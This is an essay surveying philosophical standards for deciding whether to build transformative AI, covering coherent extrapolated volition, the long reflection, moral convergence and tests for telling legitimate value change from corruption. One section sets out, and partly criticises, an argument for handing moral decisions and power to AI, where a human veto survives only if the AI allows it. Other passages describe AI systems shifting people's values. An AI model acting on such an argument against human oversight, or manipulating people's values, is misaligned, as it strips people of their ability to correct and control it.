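In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a method as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that prediction.

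In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would ask for if he knew better his *volition*. To find humanity's volition, the AI imagines people changed in four ways:

- They know more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes.
- They think faster, so they notice better ways of getting what they want.
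- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition does not include the killing.
- They have "grown up farther together". The AI predicts how people would influence each other, since conclusions that each of them reached alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide.

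A desire counts only if the person would want it to count. The AI may also rewrite the procedure, or replace it with something quite different, if people would want that.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, specifies that the AI extrapolates what currently existing humans would want and acts on whatever most of them would predictably agree on. Future people therefore matter only as much as the improved versions of present people would care about them. The proposal still judges by present values, but corrects them first.

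The word "coherent" concerns how the AI handles disagreement. The AI acts where many people's volitions strongly agree and few strongly oppose them. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. A volition also counts for less if the AI cannot predict it (Yudkowsky calls this *spread*) or if it contradicts itself (*muddle*), as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. It also counts for less the harder it would be to explain to the person as she is now (*distance*).

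These weaknesses reduce the power to steer humanity towards a particular future more than the power to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would adore cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should stop or ask its programmers and not guess. (Later in the same essay he had second thoughts about making his rules on agreement part of the starting procedure, because a system that begins with compromise may never escape it.)

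He also wanted a method that enemies could accept. He imagines terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither he nor the terrorists would want the other side to build its present convictions into the system. Each would rather have the other extrapolate what everyone would want.

But somebody might have to check the result before the AI acted on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. A good future would probably shock the judge, though. Many American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. The judge would block moral progress by rejecting every shocking future, but would have to reject some of them to be a safeguard.

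### Which better self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has called something like this view his best guess about what makes things valuable, but he doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. The view is uncontroversial when reflection only corrects factual mistakes. For example, a man might want his puppy to be happy without knowing that it is a robot without feelings, and learning the truth would correct his mistake. Conflicts among a person's own values are harder to resolve by reflection.

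Carlsmith compares people with a machine that has "maximize paperclips" written in one part of its program. Its owners could make it smarter and better informed without changing that line. Human desires, principles and habits are too tangled together for anyone to isolate a goal in this way. Reflection is supposed to form settled values out of them, so nobody can test a method of reflection by checking whether it preserves values that were already settled.

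Suppose a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist would probably call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterward she would think it had enlightened her. What her ideal self wants depends heavily on whether that self has read the novel, and Carlsmith examines several ways of deciding whether it has.

One option is to require full information, which would include the novel. But a mind that knew everything would be nothing like a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny machines bouncing light around in intricate patterns. This being cannot explain the appeal, except to say it is a little like happiness, and admits that the patterns are probably not conscious. If the actual Carlsmith could create either this world or one full of happy puppies,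 it isn't obvious that he should defer to this being. Facts also leave some questions open, such as how much weight to give a simple moral principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition.

People could instead rely on the methods of reflection they already favour, but they may be torn between methods just as they are between values. And if whatever method a person now prefers is automatically right for her, she can never discover that she was wrong to prefer it.

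It also doesn't help to use the method of reflection that people would choose after ideal reflection, because we would first need to know which method is ideal. This is like telling a committee to pick its voting system by using the best voting system. Almost any method could pass this test, because a method can lead people to endorse it, just as an outcome can. For example, a cult that brainwashes its members can easily teach them that its training leads to wisdom.

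Carlsmith also finds no natural point at which idealized reflection should stop. If ten copies of him think about a question for a thousand years, a hundred copies could check their work for a million years. He concludes that imagined better selves are useful advisers, but that actual people still have to decide which of them to trust. People can only make that decision using the same values they wanted those selves to judge.

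### Two arguments and two answers

The order in which people hear arguments could alone change what they conclude. Suppose Ines has no firm view about transformative AI and will hear two arguments. The argument from independence is that a life run by somebody else is not really one's own, however well they run it. The argument from welfare is that making one's own decisions matters only because it usually makes life go better, so people would lose nothing by leaving their decisions to an AI that made them better.

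If Ines hears the argument for independence first, she comes to value independence for its own sake. The welfare argument then seems to rest on an unjustified assumption that only results matter. If she hears the welfare argument first, she comes to see independence as a tool. The argument for independence then seems like sentimental attachment to a tool people no longer need.

| What Ines hears first | Build | Do not build |
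|---|---|---|
| Independence | 2 | 7 |
| Welfare | 8 | 5 |

Both versions of Ines know the same facts, have heard the same arguments and hold consistent values. Each can explain where the other went wrong. If what is good for Ines is whatever her ideal self would want, she has two ideal selves who want opposite things.

Averaging over her possible reflections doesn't solve the problem, because somebody would still have to decide what share *s* of them begin with welfare. Building scores 8s + 2(1 − s) and not building scores 5s + 7(1 − s), so building wins if *s* is above 62.5%. With ten arguments instead of two, there would be more than 3.6 million possible orders.

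A defender of the standard could object that Ines is not reflecting well. Someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem ends up with the same probabilities whatever order the evidence comes in, and perhaps ideal reflection on values should work the same way. This would be a good objection if the arguments were evidence about a moral truth, as some philosophers think. If there is no such truth, it is hard to say what Ines has got wrong. A rule against methods whose results depend on the order of the arguments would also disqualify both of her reflections and leave her as undecided as she was at the start.

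The same thing could happen to a population. If everyone started with Ines's exact values, but half heard one argument first and half heard the other, they would end up evenly divided. Yudkowsky would count this as spread, and his AI would try to keep both options open. That is difficult when the question is whether to do something irreversible.

### Settling for agreement

Real arguments may not work like these two. Both versions of Ines might reach the same view if they reflected enough, and many different methods of reflection might also lead to it. Carlsmith treats this as a hope that nobody can currently confirm.

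Carlsmith also suggests that people could live with some disagreement between methods. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a person must lose to be bald. Similarly, none of his plausible ideal selves would spend a fortune on eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do that even if they disagreed about much else.

For humanity, this suggests trusting reflection only where all reasonable methods agree. Suppose there are three such methods and three options:

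| Method of reflection | Build now, one company in control | Build slowly, power widely shared | Do not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person alone, with full information | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| A long debate among everybody | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Reflection within each person's own tradition | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Building under one company's control ranks last under every method, so people could reject that option without knowing which method was best. The other two options rank differently depending on the method, so the standard doesn't determine which of them is better. The scores are made up, but real disagreements could easily follow this pattern, because concentrated power threatens almost anything a person might turn out to value.

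Somebody still has to decide which methods are reasonable. If a method that leads people to worship the company counted as reasonable, there would be no conclusion that all reasonable methods reach. But deciding which methods are reasonable is easier than choosing the best one, because people who disagree about the best method can often agree that a particular method is terrible.

Some people think it is rational to bet that good methods of reflection will agree. If they do, someone who ignores them will miss the right answer, and if they don't, she supposedly loses nothing by following one of them. This is reasonable for someone who has no idea what she values. But someone who firmly believes that people should run their own lives might give up that belief for a result that depended on which argument came first.

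### The long reflection

Yudkowsky would have an AI simulate humanity's reflection, but people could also try to carry it out themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. In the first, people reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level. In the second, the *long reflection*, they work out what kind of future would be best, and only then, in the third, do they try to bring it about. The philosopher William MacAskill has also promoted this idea. The reflection might last for centuries, and most people would go on with their ordinary lives meanwhile.

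This has an advantage over extrapolation, because everyone could follow the debate and see why opinions were changing. It also has obvious practical problems, and critics including Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have attacked it. Hanson pointed out in 2021 that ordinary choices by many people add up, within decades, to changes that nobody can practically reverse. To keep its options open, the world would have to prevent many of these changes, which would probably require a powerful world government. That government might never decide to end the reflection and give up its power.

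Supporters can answer that only a few kinds of irreversible action, such as settling other star systems, need to wait. This is a fair answer, but building transformative AI would presumably be one of those actions, and competition makes it especially hard to postpone. Hanson also complains more broadly that people who worry about AI want too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this complaint implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

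The reflection would also change the people doing it. After three centuries of peace and stability, they might care more about safety and less about adventure than people do now. Their conclusions would then depend partly on the conditions they had lived in, however carefully they had argued.

### Whether people would converge

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) is pessimistic about how far reflection would make people's moral views converge. In one of the essays, he and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, even under fairly good conditions. (Those who reject moral truth can read "correct" as what they themselves would prefer after ideal reflection.)

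People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is shallow, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. With much better technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly wanted anything, which the second might regard as a disaster.

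Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a revelation while the American government was trying to stamp the practice out. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If AI made groups less dependent on each other's approval, they would face less pressure of this kind.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move much further apart as they reflect more. Two walkers who start from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk on a plane, a two-dimensional version of the coin-toss model of moral change. In their model, two walkers typically end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from their starting point, and both distances keep growing.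 Advanced technology could drive people apart faster by letting them alter their own minds or consult AI advisers with different training and personalities.

In the model, nothing pulls the walkers in any particular direction. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, their paths would converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not think history shows this happening. Many societies have moved towards liberal values, but they think one contingent wave of change could have produced the same pattern. They also mention a study, which they had not checked, in which Western views on questions such as divorce and homosexuality moved away from African and Asian views over forty years.

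They place more hope in partial convergence. If some people reach the correct view and care about acting on it, they could trade with everyone else, giving way on matters that others care about more. Partly because of arguments like this, MacAskill now thinks a future in which humanity survives would on average be 5% to 10% as good as the best feasible one, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. His figure is still low because he thinks only a few possible futures are close to the best. If many different futures would be almost equally good, convergence matters much less.

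*Better Futures* also introduces *viatopia*, which MacAskill develops in *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. A viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one version. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but can see that a good education would help. A society in viatopia might have plenty of resources, little risk of catastrophe, many options still open, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

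Most items on this list would be useful whichever method of reflection was best, so the list fits well with relying on agreement between methods. The exception is the item about better arguments. The two versions of Ines would disagree about which argument should win, and the people designing the debates would have to take a side on such questions.

### Reflecting with the help of AI

Humanity may not be able to reflect well enough without AI. Nobody can follow every relevant argument, and Yudkowsky's procedure requires a machine that can predict how billions of people would think and influence each other. Such a machine would be transformative AI, so it could help humanity with later decisions but not with the decision whether to build it.

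Weaker AI could help sooner, as an adviser. But even if it had the data that Villiger says it lacks, it might change the values of the people it advised, as models briefly did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose a society consults AI for twenty years about whether to build a much more powerful system, and support for building it rises from 30% to 80%. The AI may have cleared up misunderstandings, or people may have grown comfortable with AI and come to want more of it. The survey results would be the same in both cases. Asking people why they changed their minds would not help much, since most would sincerely say they had learned something.

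One possible test is whether the advisers could have persuaded people of the opposite just as easily. If so, people's agreement is little evidence that the advisers are right. Researchers could try this on a small scale by giving similar groups advisers with opposite instructions. But Carlsmith points out that many ordinary attachments would fail this test too. People who love their home town would usually have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and few of them think this makes their love a mistake.

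People could also consult AI advisers from several competing companies and trust only the claims on which the advisers agreed. This would protect against one company's bias, but not against biases the models shared from training on much the same text. Keeping some groups away from AI advisers would provide a better comparison, as long as those groups had other good sources of facts.

### Handing the decision to AI

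If AI could reflect better than people, humanity might do best to let it make the most important moral decisions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends this proposal. The author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which labels it a personal guest post.

The argument is that AI could eventually surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can aim for compassion and honesty, whereas evolution was not directed at either. If people today overlook serious wrongs, as Williams argues, an AI that carefully examined its values might notice them. These wrongs might include the suffering of wild animals and of conscious machines. People who merely took the AI's advice would probably ignore the parts they disliked, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it.

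Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to AI systems that had shown themselves to be aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and willing to keep revising their values, and that had made good decisions when less was at stake. He thinks these systems should follow the moral truths if there are any, and otherwise seek a compromise among the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. If 50% of people would adopt one theory, 30% another and 20% a third, the AI would decide as a parliament might if its seats were divided in those proportions. He guesses that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best outcome, and that a future guided by no moral view would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the best outcome.

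The AI might reach conclusions that people find alien or repellent. One answer is a deal in which people keep the solar system while the AI uses distant galaxies for whatever is morally best. Many people care little about distant galaxies and would be satisfied with this, but the author admits that it might not work if the AI's plans were horrifying. For example, the AI might fill those galaxies with vast numbers of people whose lives were barely worth living, having concluded that this was better than creating fewer, happier people.

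Another answer is that values will drift anyway unless somebody locks them in. Locking them in would be terrible, so it would be better for good reasoning to guide the changes than whatever helps values spread. This is persuasive about the very distant future but less so about the next century, when people could still argue about each change and resist some.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people have reason to do what they would want to do after reflection. For example, someone about to drink from a glass of poison should put it down, because she would if she knew what was in it. Everyone who wants to live would do the same, whatever else they had learned first, but a person's better selves may disagree about values, as Ines's do. The proposed compromise has the same problem, because the number of seats each theory gets depends on how people reflect.

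The proposal's weakest point is how people would know that an AI was good at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers and designing tests, but also expects that a good AI would hold views people don't, and that its most valuable advice would be what they least want to hear. Since a corrupted AI would also give unwelcome advice, philosophers appalled by a recommendation could not tell from it whether the AI understood morality better than they did or was corrupted.

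The author compares a human veto over AI to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen, for years the world's best chess player. A beginner who doesn't understand Carlsen's moves can still see that he wins, but no similar result would show that an AI was right about ethics. The author acknowledges that ethics may be harder to verify than other subjects, and leaves a fuller answer to later essays.

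A mistaken handover of power to AI would be less serious if people could reverse it, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process for doing so, at least if the handover happens early. But a full handover would eventually put AI in charge of the legal system, so people could use the process only if the AI let them. They would be safer delegating limited decisions whose results they could judge and reverse. The decision to build transformative AI is not one of these, and people would have to make it before they had the supposedly wiser AI.

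## Telling corruption from growth

All the standards discussed so far depend at some point on telling good changes in values from bad ones. Even people who judge by their present values usually want their descendants to be free to grow wiser without AI corrupting them.

A value change is *legitimate* if the new values deserve authority because of how they came about or what they are. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed tests for legitimacy. Some concern the process, some compare the old values with the new ones, and some concern only the result.

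### How the change came about

In her online essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring at first but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens carefully for several weeks, goes to concerts and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it only because she joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological coercion on its members. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it. Ammann thinks the main difference is that Daniel could slow down, stop or change direction whenever he liked.

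Daniel's suspicion is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a *proleptic* reason, one based on a value he can only partly grasp so far. Such reasons help explain how someone can rationally work towards a value they do not yet hold.

A process test usually includes a ban on deception, because people who change their values because of a falsehood might have kept them if they had known the truth. The ban would stop a company from teaching people to obey AI by inventing statistics about how much longer obedient people live. But true statements can also mislead. An AI could make people hostile to immigrants by telling them about every burglary by an immigrant and no other burglaries.

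Another common condition is that the change must not bypass people's reason. Someone who hears an argument can examine it and reject it, which Elsa could not do with the cult's drugs. This condition is too strict if it rules out every influence other than argument. Aristotle thought moral education should shape desires through habit, and a child who learns to share because her parents make her do it every day has not weighed any arguments. An antidepressant may restore a patient's interest in her friends. Defenders of the condition have to allow some influences like these, and they need a further reason to forbid the cult's drugs.

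One could also require people to endorse every step, so that they keep control throughout, but this can fail. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill reduces his reluctance to kill by 1%. He takes one because he could do a lot of good with the money, and then he minds the next one slightly less. After a hundred pills, he would have about 37% of his original reluctance (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), although he agreed to every one. The requirement also excludes good changes that nobody can stop halfway, such as becoming a parent.

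AI products may rarely resemble Elsa's cult. Finley, another of Ammann's characters, becomes obsessed with jazz after an algorithm repeatedly recommends videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and the company built the algorithm to make money. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting their wants to what is available. If satisfied wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from the fox would not harm him. Elster found this hard to accept, because the fox stopped wanting the grapes only when he realized he could not have them.

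Elster's test is whether people's wants have shrunk to fit their options. A woman in a country that bars women from universities may say she never wanted to study, but the ban may have shaped what she wants, so her contentment is poor evidence that the country is just. People governed by AI might similarly say that they never wanted political power.

But adapting can be sensible. A runner who loses a leg may deliberately take up chess and come to love it. Elster calls this *character planning* and approves of it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains how this differs from the fox's adaptation. Elster describes adaptation like the fox's as a merely causal process, but character planning has causes too. He also says that it happens without the person's awareness, but so does the process that makes us hungry. Finally, he suggests that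 people who plan their characters follow their preferences about what to prefer, whereas the fox follows a mere drive. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman challenged views of this kind by imagining a wife whose preference about what to prefer is the oppressive one, because she has learned to want to be obedient and therefore suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes.

Colburn explains adaptive preferences as the result of *covert influence*, which the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he realized he thought so only because he couldn't reach them, whereas the runner knows why she took up chess. This suggests testing a preference by telling people where it came from and seeing whether they still hold it.

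Elster's test cannot detect corruption by new temptations. A woman who becomes addicted to gambling when a casino opens near her home has more options than before, so she has not reduced her wants to match a narrower set of options.

### Comparing the old view with the new one

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people despair of settling moral disputes because they look for a criterion that both sides accept and that proves one of them right. He proposes instead examining the move from one view to the other, and counting it as a gain if it corrects an error and the reverse move would not.

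One of his examples comes from physics. Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon, and they knew this was a problem. Physicists who accepted inertia could explain both the cannonball's flight and why the Aristotelians had struggled with it. Nobody could give an equally plausible account of moving from inertia back to Aristotle's view.

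Taylor applies the same reasoning to pain. In the mid-eighteenth century, people took their children to watch executioners torture a criminal to death. He thinks these spectators already regarded pain as bad but believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the universe and a terrible punishment restored it. Once people gave up this picture of the universe, they had much less reason to let anything outweigh the badness of pain. A spectator could therefore have seen, by his own standards, why the torture should stop. Taylor accepts that attitudes to pain had other causes too, and that his argument works only if people were right to give up the old picture.

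The test works well against people who defend atrocities because they rarely claim that killing innocent people is fine. They usually claim that their victims are dangerous or not fully human, which Taylor calls special pleading. Critics can refute such claims without first persuading anyone to accept a new moral principle.

This test is stricter than asking later people whether they are glad, because earlier people must also be able to recognize the error. Ines's two reflections about AI fail it because neither version of her could get the other to recognize an error.

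Taylor admits that some cultures may have too little in common for such arguments to work. Levy is more sceptical in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*. He thinks Taylor's appeal to what all humans share may succeed in Taylor's chosen case but does not generalize, and that a relativist can accept all of Taylor's evidence about transitions. A relativist might say, for instance, that the winners of any dispute can tell a story in which the losers were confused. People who had AI to write their histories could easily produce many such stories.

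The idea of comparing values has also inspired a procedure for training AI. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a trial in which a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The chatbot helped participants describe what mattered to them in that situation, and they then judged which of two such descriptions was wiser. The trial combined these judgements into a network called a *moral graph*. Of the participants, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled them experts.

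The trial suggests that people who disagree about politics can agree about which considerations are wiser. But a vote about wisdom does not show that anyone has corrected an error, and a chatbot that helps people put their values into words may influence those values.

### Results, and the meaning of growth

A good process can have a bad result. A man could read widely, argue honestly with his friends, endorse every step and still end up a convinced racist. A bad process can also have a good result, as when a bigot gives up his prejudice because he believes a false story about a foreigner who saved his grandfather's life. Saying that the racist got worse and the bigot got better requires a standard for judging results, such as less suffering or more kindness.

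Outcome tests can justify too much, however. Suppose pressing a button would make everyone in the world peaceful without their knowledge. If only suffering counted, somebody should probably press it. Many people would hesitate, partly because whoever built that button could build others. The source of the standard for judging outcomes is also unclear, since people whose values change may give up the standard too. Ammann defines legitimacy by the process for this reason.

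What counts as a good result depends partly on whether there are moral truths. *Moral realists* believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. For a realist, growth means getting closer to the truth, and a good process matters largely because it tends to lead there. If slavery is wrong in this sense, a society that gave it up only because machines were cheaper than slaves would still have moved in the right direction.

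*Anti-realists* deny that there are such truths. They can still condemn slavery as firmly as anyone, but when they call a change growth, they mean that it is an improvement by some set of values. These are usually their own values, or those the people concerned would hold if they were better informed and more consistent. Suppose people today and people in 2100 are equally well informed and consistent, but disagree about the value of independence. A realist can say that at least one group is mistaken. An anti-realist cannot appeal to a truth that one group has missed, so she may care more about how the later group came to hold its values.

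Realists have a different worry, about where values come from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origins of human values to question whether they are a good guide to what is right. People may care more about their own children than about strangers' because this helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not it is justified. One could say the same about values that spread because they kept people paying for AI services. But since present values have evolutionary origins too, a realist cannot simply treat them as a healthy baseline for judging whether AI has corrupted people.

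### Rules for AI that changes people

Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent people from changing them legitimately. The second danger is easy to overlook because nothing seems to happen. She explains it using the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*. People tend to notice what they care about, and if they express a value as a number, they mostly notice what affects the number. Teachers who judge students by their grades may pay less attention to curiosity and eventually stop recognizing it.

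AI could make this worse. A manager reading job applications might find an unusual candidate and realize that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. If an AI ranked the applicants by the firm's existing criteria, the manager might never see that candidate. An assistant that chose people's hobbies to match their current tastes could prevent discoveries like Daniel's. Ammann describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure its effects. Developers could also design assistants to suggest unfamiliar things.

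An AI system would not avoid both dangers just by giving people what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a system that recorded only preferences would miss what people use to criticize and revise them. They would instead hold AI to standards suited to its social role. Aiming for what a person would want if she were well informed does not help when her values change through drift, deliberate effort or a transformative experience, because her new preferences may be no better informed than her old ones.

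According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant would not assume that it knew what a person wanted, or pretend that one option was best when she faced a hard choice. It would let her values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating her. This is sensible, but developers would still have to decide which influences were manipulative, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to do so.

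Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to be more specific. They treat people's preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through goals and commitments to lasting values, and propose five limits on how AI may affect them:

- *Inner coherence*: AI should not create too much conflict between the layers, for instance by feeding a want that undermines a commitment.
- *Reflective endorsement*: people should be able to look back at the end without much regret.
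- *Bounded influence*: AI should not move people's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity*: AI should not make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain it is what people want, the more AI should keep their options open.

The limit on influence shows how hard it is to turn such ideas into rules. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences people are expected to have with the AI and those they would have had under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

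Δ(t) ≤ δ at every *t*, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose B is 10 and an AI makes people permanently one point more compassionate on some scale. Each period adds one point to the total, which passes 10 in the eleventh period, although people haven't changed since the first. A four-point swing towards cruelty that lasted two periods would add only 8, so it would be allowed if δ was at least 4. The rule therefore restricts lasting changes the most, including any real moral growth. Developers could raise B, but this would also allow more lasting corruption.

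Kanwal and Tran admit that their limits are "not uniquely correct", and that people's existing preferences are a poor baseline if they involve harms such as discrimination. Reflective endorsement is also flawed as a test, because an outcome that makes people endorse it would pass easily.

### Four changes

The table shows where the tests give different results by applying them to four changes that might follow from transformative AI. The outcome test here judges each change by the happiness of everyone who can feel, which is only one possible standard.

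| | Process | Elster | Taylor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses true arguments to persuade people to stop wanting criminals to suffer | Passes if the arguments were not one-sided | Passes | Passes if the old view rested on an error its holders could recognize | Passes if crime does not rise |
| People come to prefer AI companions to human friends | Depends on how companies design them | Fails if human friends had become hard to find | Depends on why friendship matters | Passes if people are happier |
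| Abundance ends respect for hard work | Hard to apply | Fails if people dismiss work only because nobody needs theirs | Passes for those who respected work because it was necessary | Passes if people are happier |
| People extend moral concern to AI systems | Fails if companies made AI seem to suffer in order to sell it | Passes | Passes if AI can suffer | Passes if AI can suffer |

A process may be unfair even if all the arguments in it are true. AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seemed to come from volume, and someone who has heard a hundred true points for one side may never look for those on the other. A fair debate may also change people's values without correcting an error. If people wanted criminals to suffer because they thought this deterred crime, evidence could show them they were wrong. But if they simply came to care more about mercy and less about desert,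 the change could pass the process test without being a gain in Taylor's sense.

The tests disagree most about AI companions. Some people might try both human and AI company and form an informed preference for AI, as Daniel did for jazz, while others would be more like Finley. The first people to switch would leave friends who were still available, so their preference would not be adaptive. But each person who switched would make human friends scarcer. Someone who looked for friends twenty years later and found everyone at home with an AI might decide that people were tiresome anyway, which would be an adaptive preference like the fox's.

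Whether the change would be a loss also depends on what kind of goal friendship is. If Taylor stopped wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch, he would have no reason to get one. But people who stopped caring about some other goals would show themselves to be insensitive or worse. There is nothing wrong with finding better company if friendship is valuable only as pleasant company. But if caring about other people's troubles is part of being a decent person, people who lose interest in those troubles have become worse, even if they are happier.

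Process tests don't fit a decline in respect for hard work well, because they assume that a person's values change. Children might instead grow up without ever having that respect. Nobody would have deceived them or bypassed their reason, and there would be no changes in their values for them to endorse. At most, one could ask that they be able to question the values they grew up with. Elster's test gives a better reason for doubt. Abundance would give people more of almost everything, but it might take away the chance to be needed, and they might call work drudgery because they could no longer have work that mattered.

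Taylor's test gives different answers for different people. Someone who despised idleness because the idle lived off everyone else could agree that machines had removed that objection. But someone who thought effort built character would see no error in the old view and would consider abandoning it a decline.

Whether concern for AI systems would be growth depends largely on whether they can suffer, which nobody knows. If they can, people who already believe that suffering matters would have to make an arbitrary exception to ignore it. If they can't, people might sacrifice human interests for machines that feel nothing. People could also acquire a correct concern through manipulation. For example, a company might give its AI a pleading voice to keep customers attached, and the AI might happen to suffer. Elster's test is more useful for examining a refusal to care, since people who depended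 on AI labour would have a motive to decide that AI felt nothing.

Bounded influence would rule out any of these changes if it took people far enough from the baseline, whether or not they had improved.

### When the tests themselves change

All these tests are based on values, such as honesty, independence or happiness, and AI could change those too. People in 2100 might see the objection to bypassing reason as outdated, as many people today see old rules about chastity. They would then judge their values legitimate by tests that AI had helped to shape.

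One reply is that people can apply the tests to changes in the tests themselves. If companies lied to convince people that honesty did not matter, the change would fail the ban on deception, but it would pass if people reached the same conclusion through honest argument. A cult's rules can also pass their own test, however, so this consistency is not enough to show that a change is growth.

Taylor faces a similar charge, because he defends a form of argument partly by using it. He answers that his critics also rely on a standard, usually from natural science, and must explain why it should override people's best understanding of their own lives. This is a good answer to someone who claims to judge from outside all values, but it helps less against people in 2100 who simply have different values.

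Some tests for telling corruption from growth need much less agreement about values than others. Almost anyone who wants to get something right has a reason to avoid being deceived, whatever else she values, because false beliefs make her more likely to fail. This includes someone in 2100 who is wondering whether honesty matters. She also has a reason to want to be able to notice and correct her mistakes. John Stuart Mill defended free speech on similar grounds, since people have so often been wrong about what is right. Standards such as independence or happiness lack this support, because people can inquire carefully without accepting either. People today can therefore be more confident in tests that protect honest inquiry than in any particular view of where it should lead.

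This reply assumes that later people will want to know whether they are mistaken. A sufficiently contented society might not want to know, and the case for preventing that would have to rest on what people value now.

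## Ways to choose when no standard is settled

Rules that protect honest inquiry do not settle whether humanity should build transformative AI. The answer can depend on whether the choice is judged by humanity's present, later or idealized values, and nobody has shown which to use. Some philosophers have therefore looked for ways to make a transformative choice without first deciding which values to judge it by.

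One could simply pick. Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser used this word in 1977 to mean taking one of several things without preferring it, as shoppers do with identical cans of soup. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may even pick their values, since explaining why they hold those values by appealing to the values themselves would be circular. But shoppers can pick because it doesn't matter which can they take. People who disagree about AI think the choice matters enormously, and few of them would let a coin toss decide it.

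### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes choosing for the sake of *revelation*. A woman who can't know whether she would enjoy being a mother can still know whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she would become. If she wants this for its own sake, she can rationally have a child for that reason, without forecasting her later feelings or relying on other parents' reports.

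Someone could feel the same way about AI and accept some risk to find out what humanity might become. But a couple who had a child purely out of curiosity would seem to be ignoring the child's interests. The encyclopedia suggests that Paul might call this a moral objection, which would apply equally to a couple who had a child to make themselves happy. This reply may work for a person deciding about her own life, but it doesn't help much with AI, because almost everyone who would live with the result would, like the child, be living with a choice other people made.

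Revelation also gives no basis for choosing between two transformative options. A man who has to become either a soldier or a monk will discover something either way. Humanity would too, whether or not it built transformative AI. If finding out what each future is like is worth the same amount, *r*, adding *r* to both scores leaves their order unchanged.

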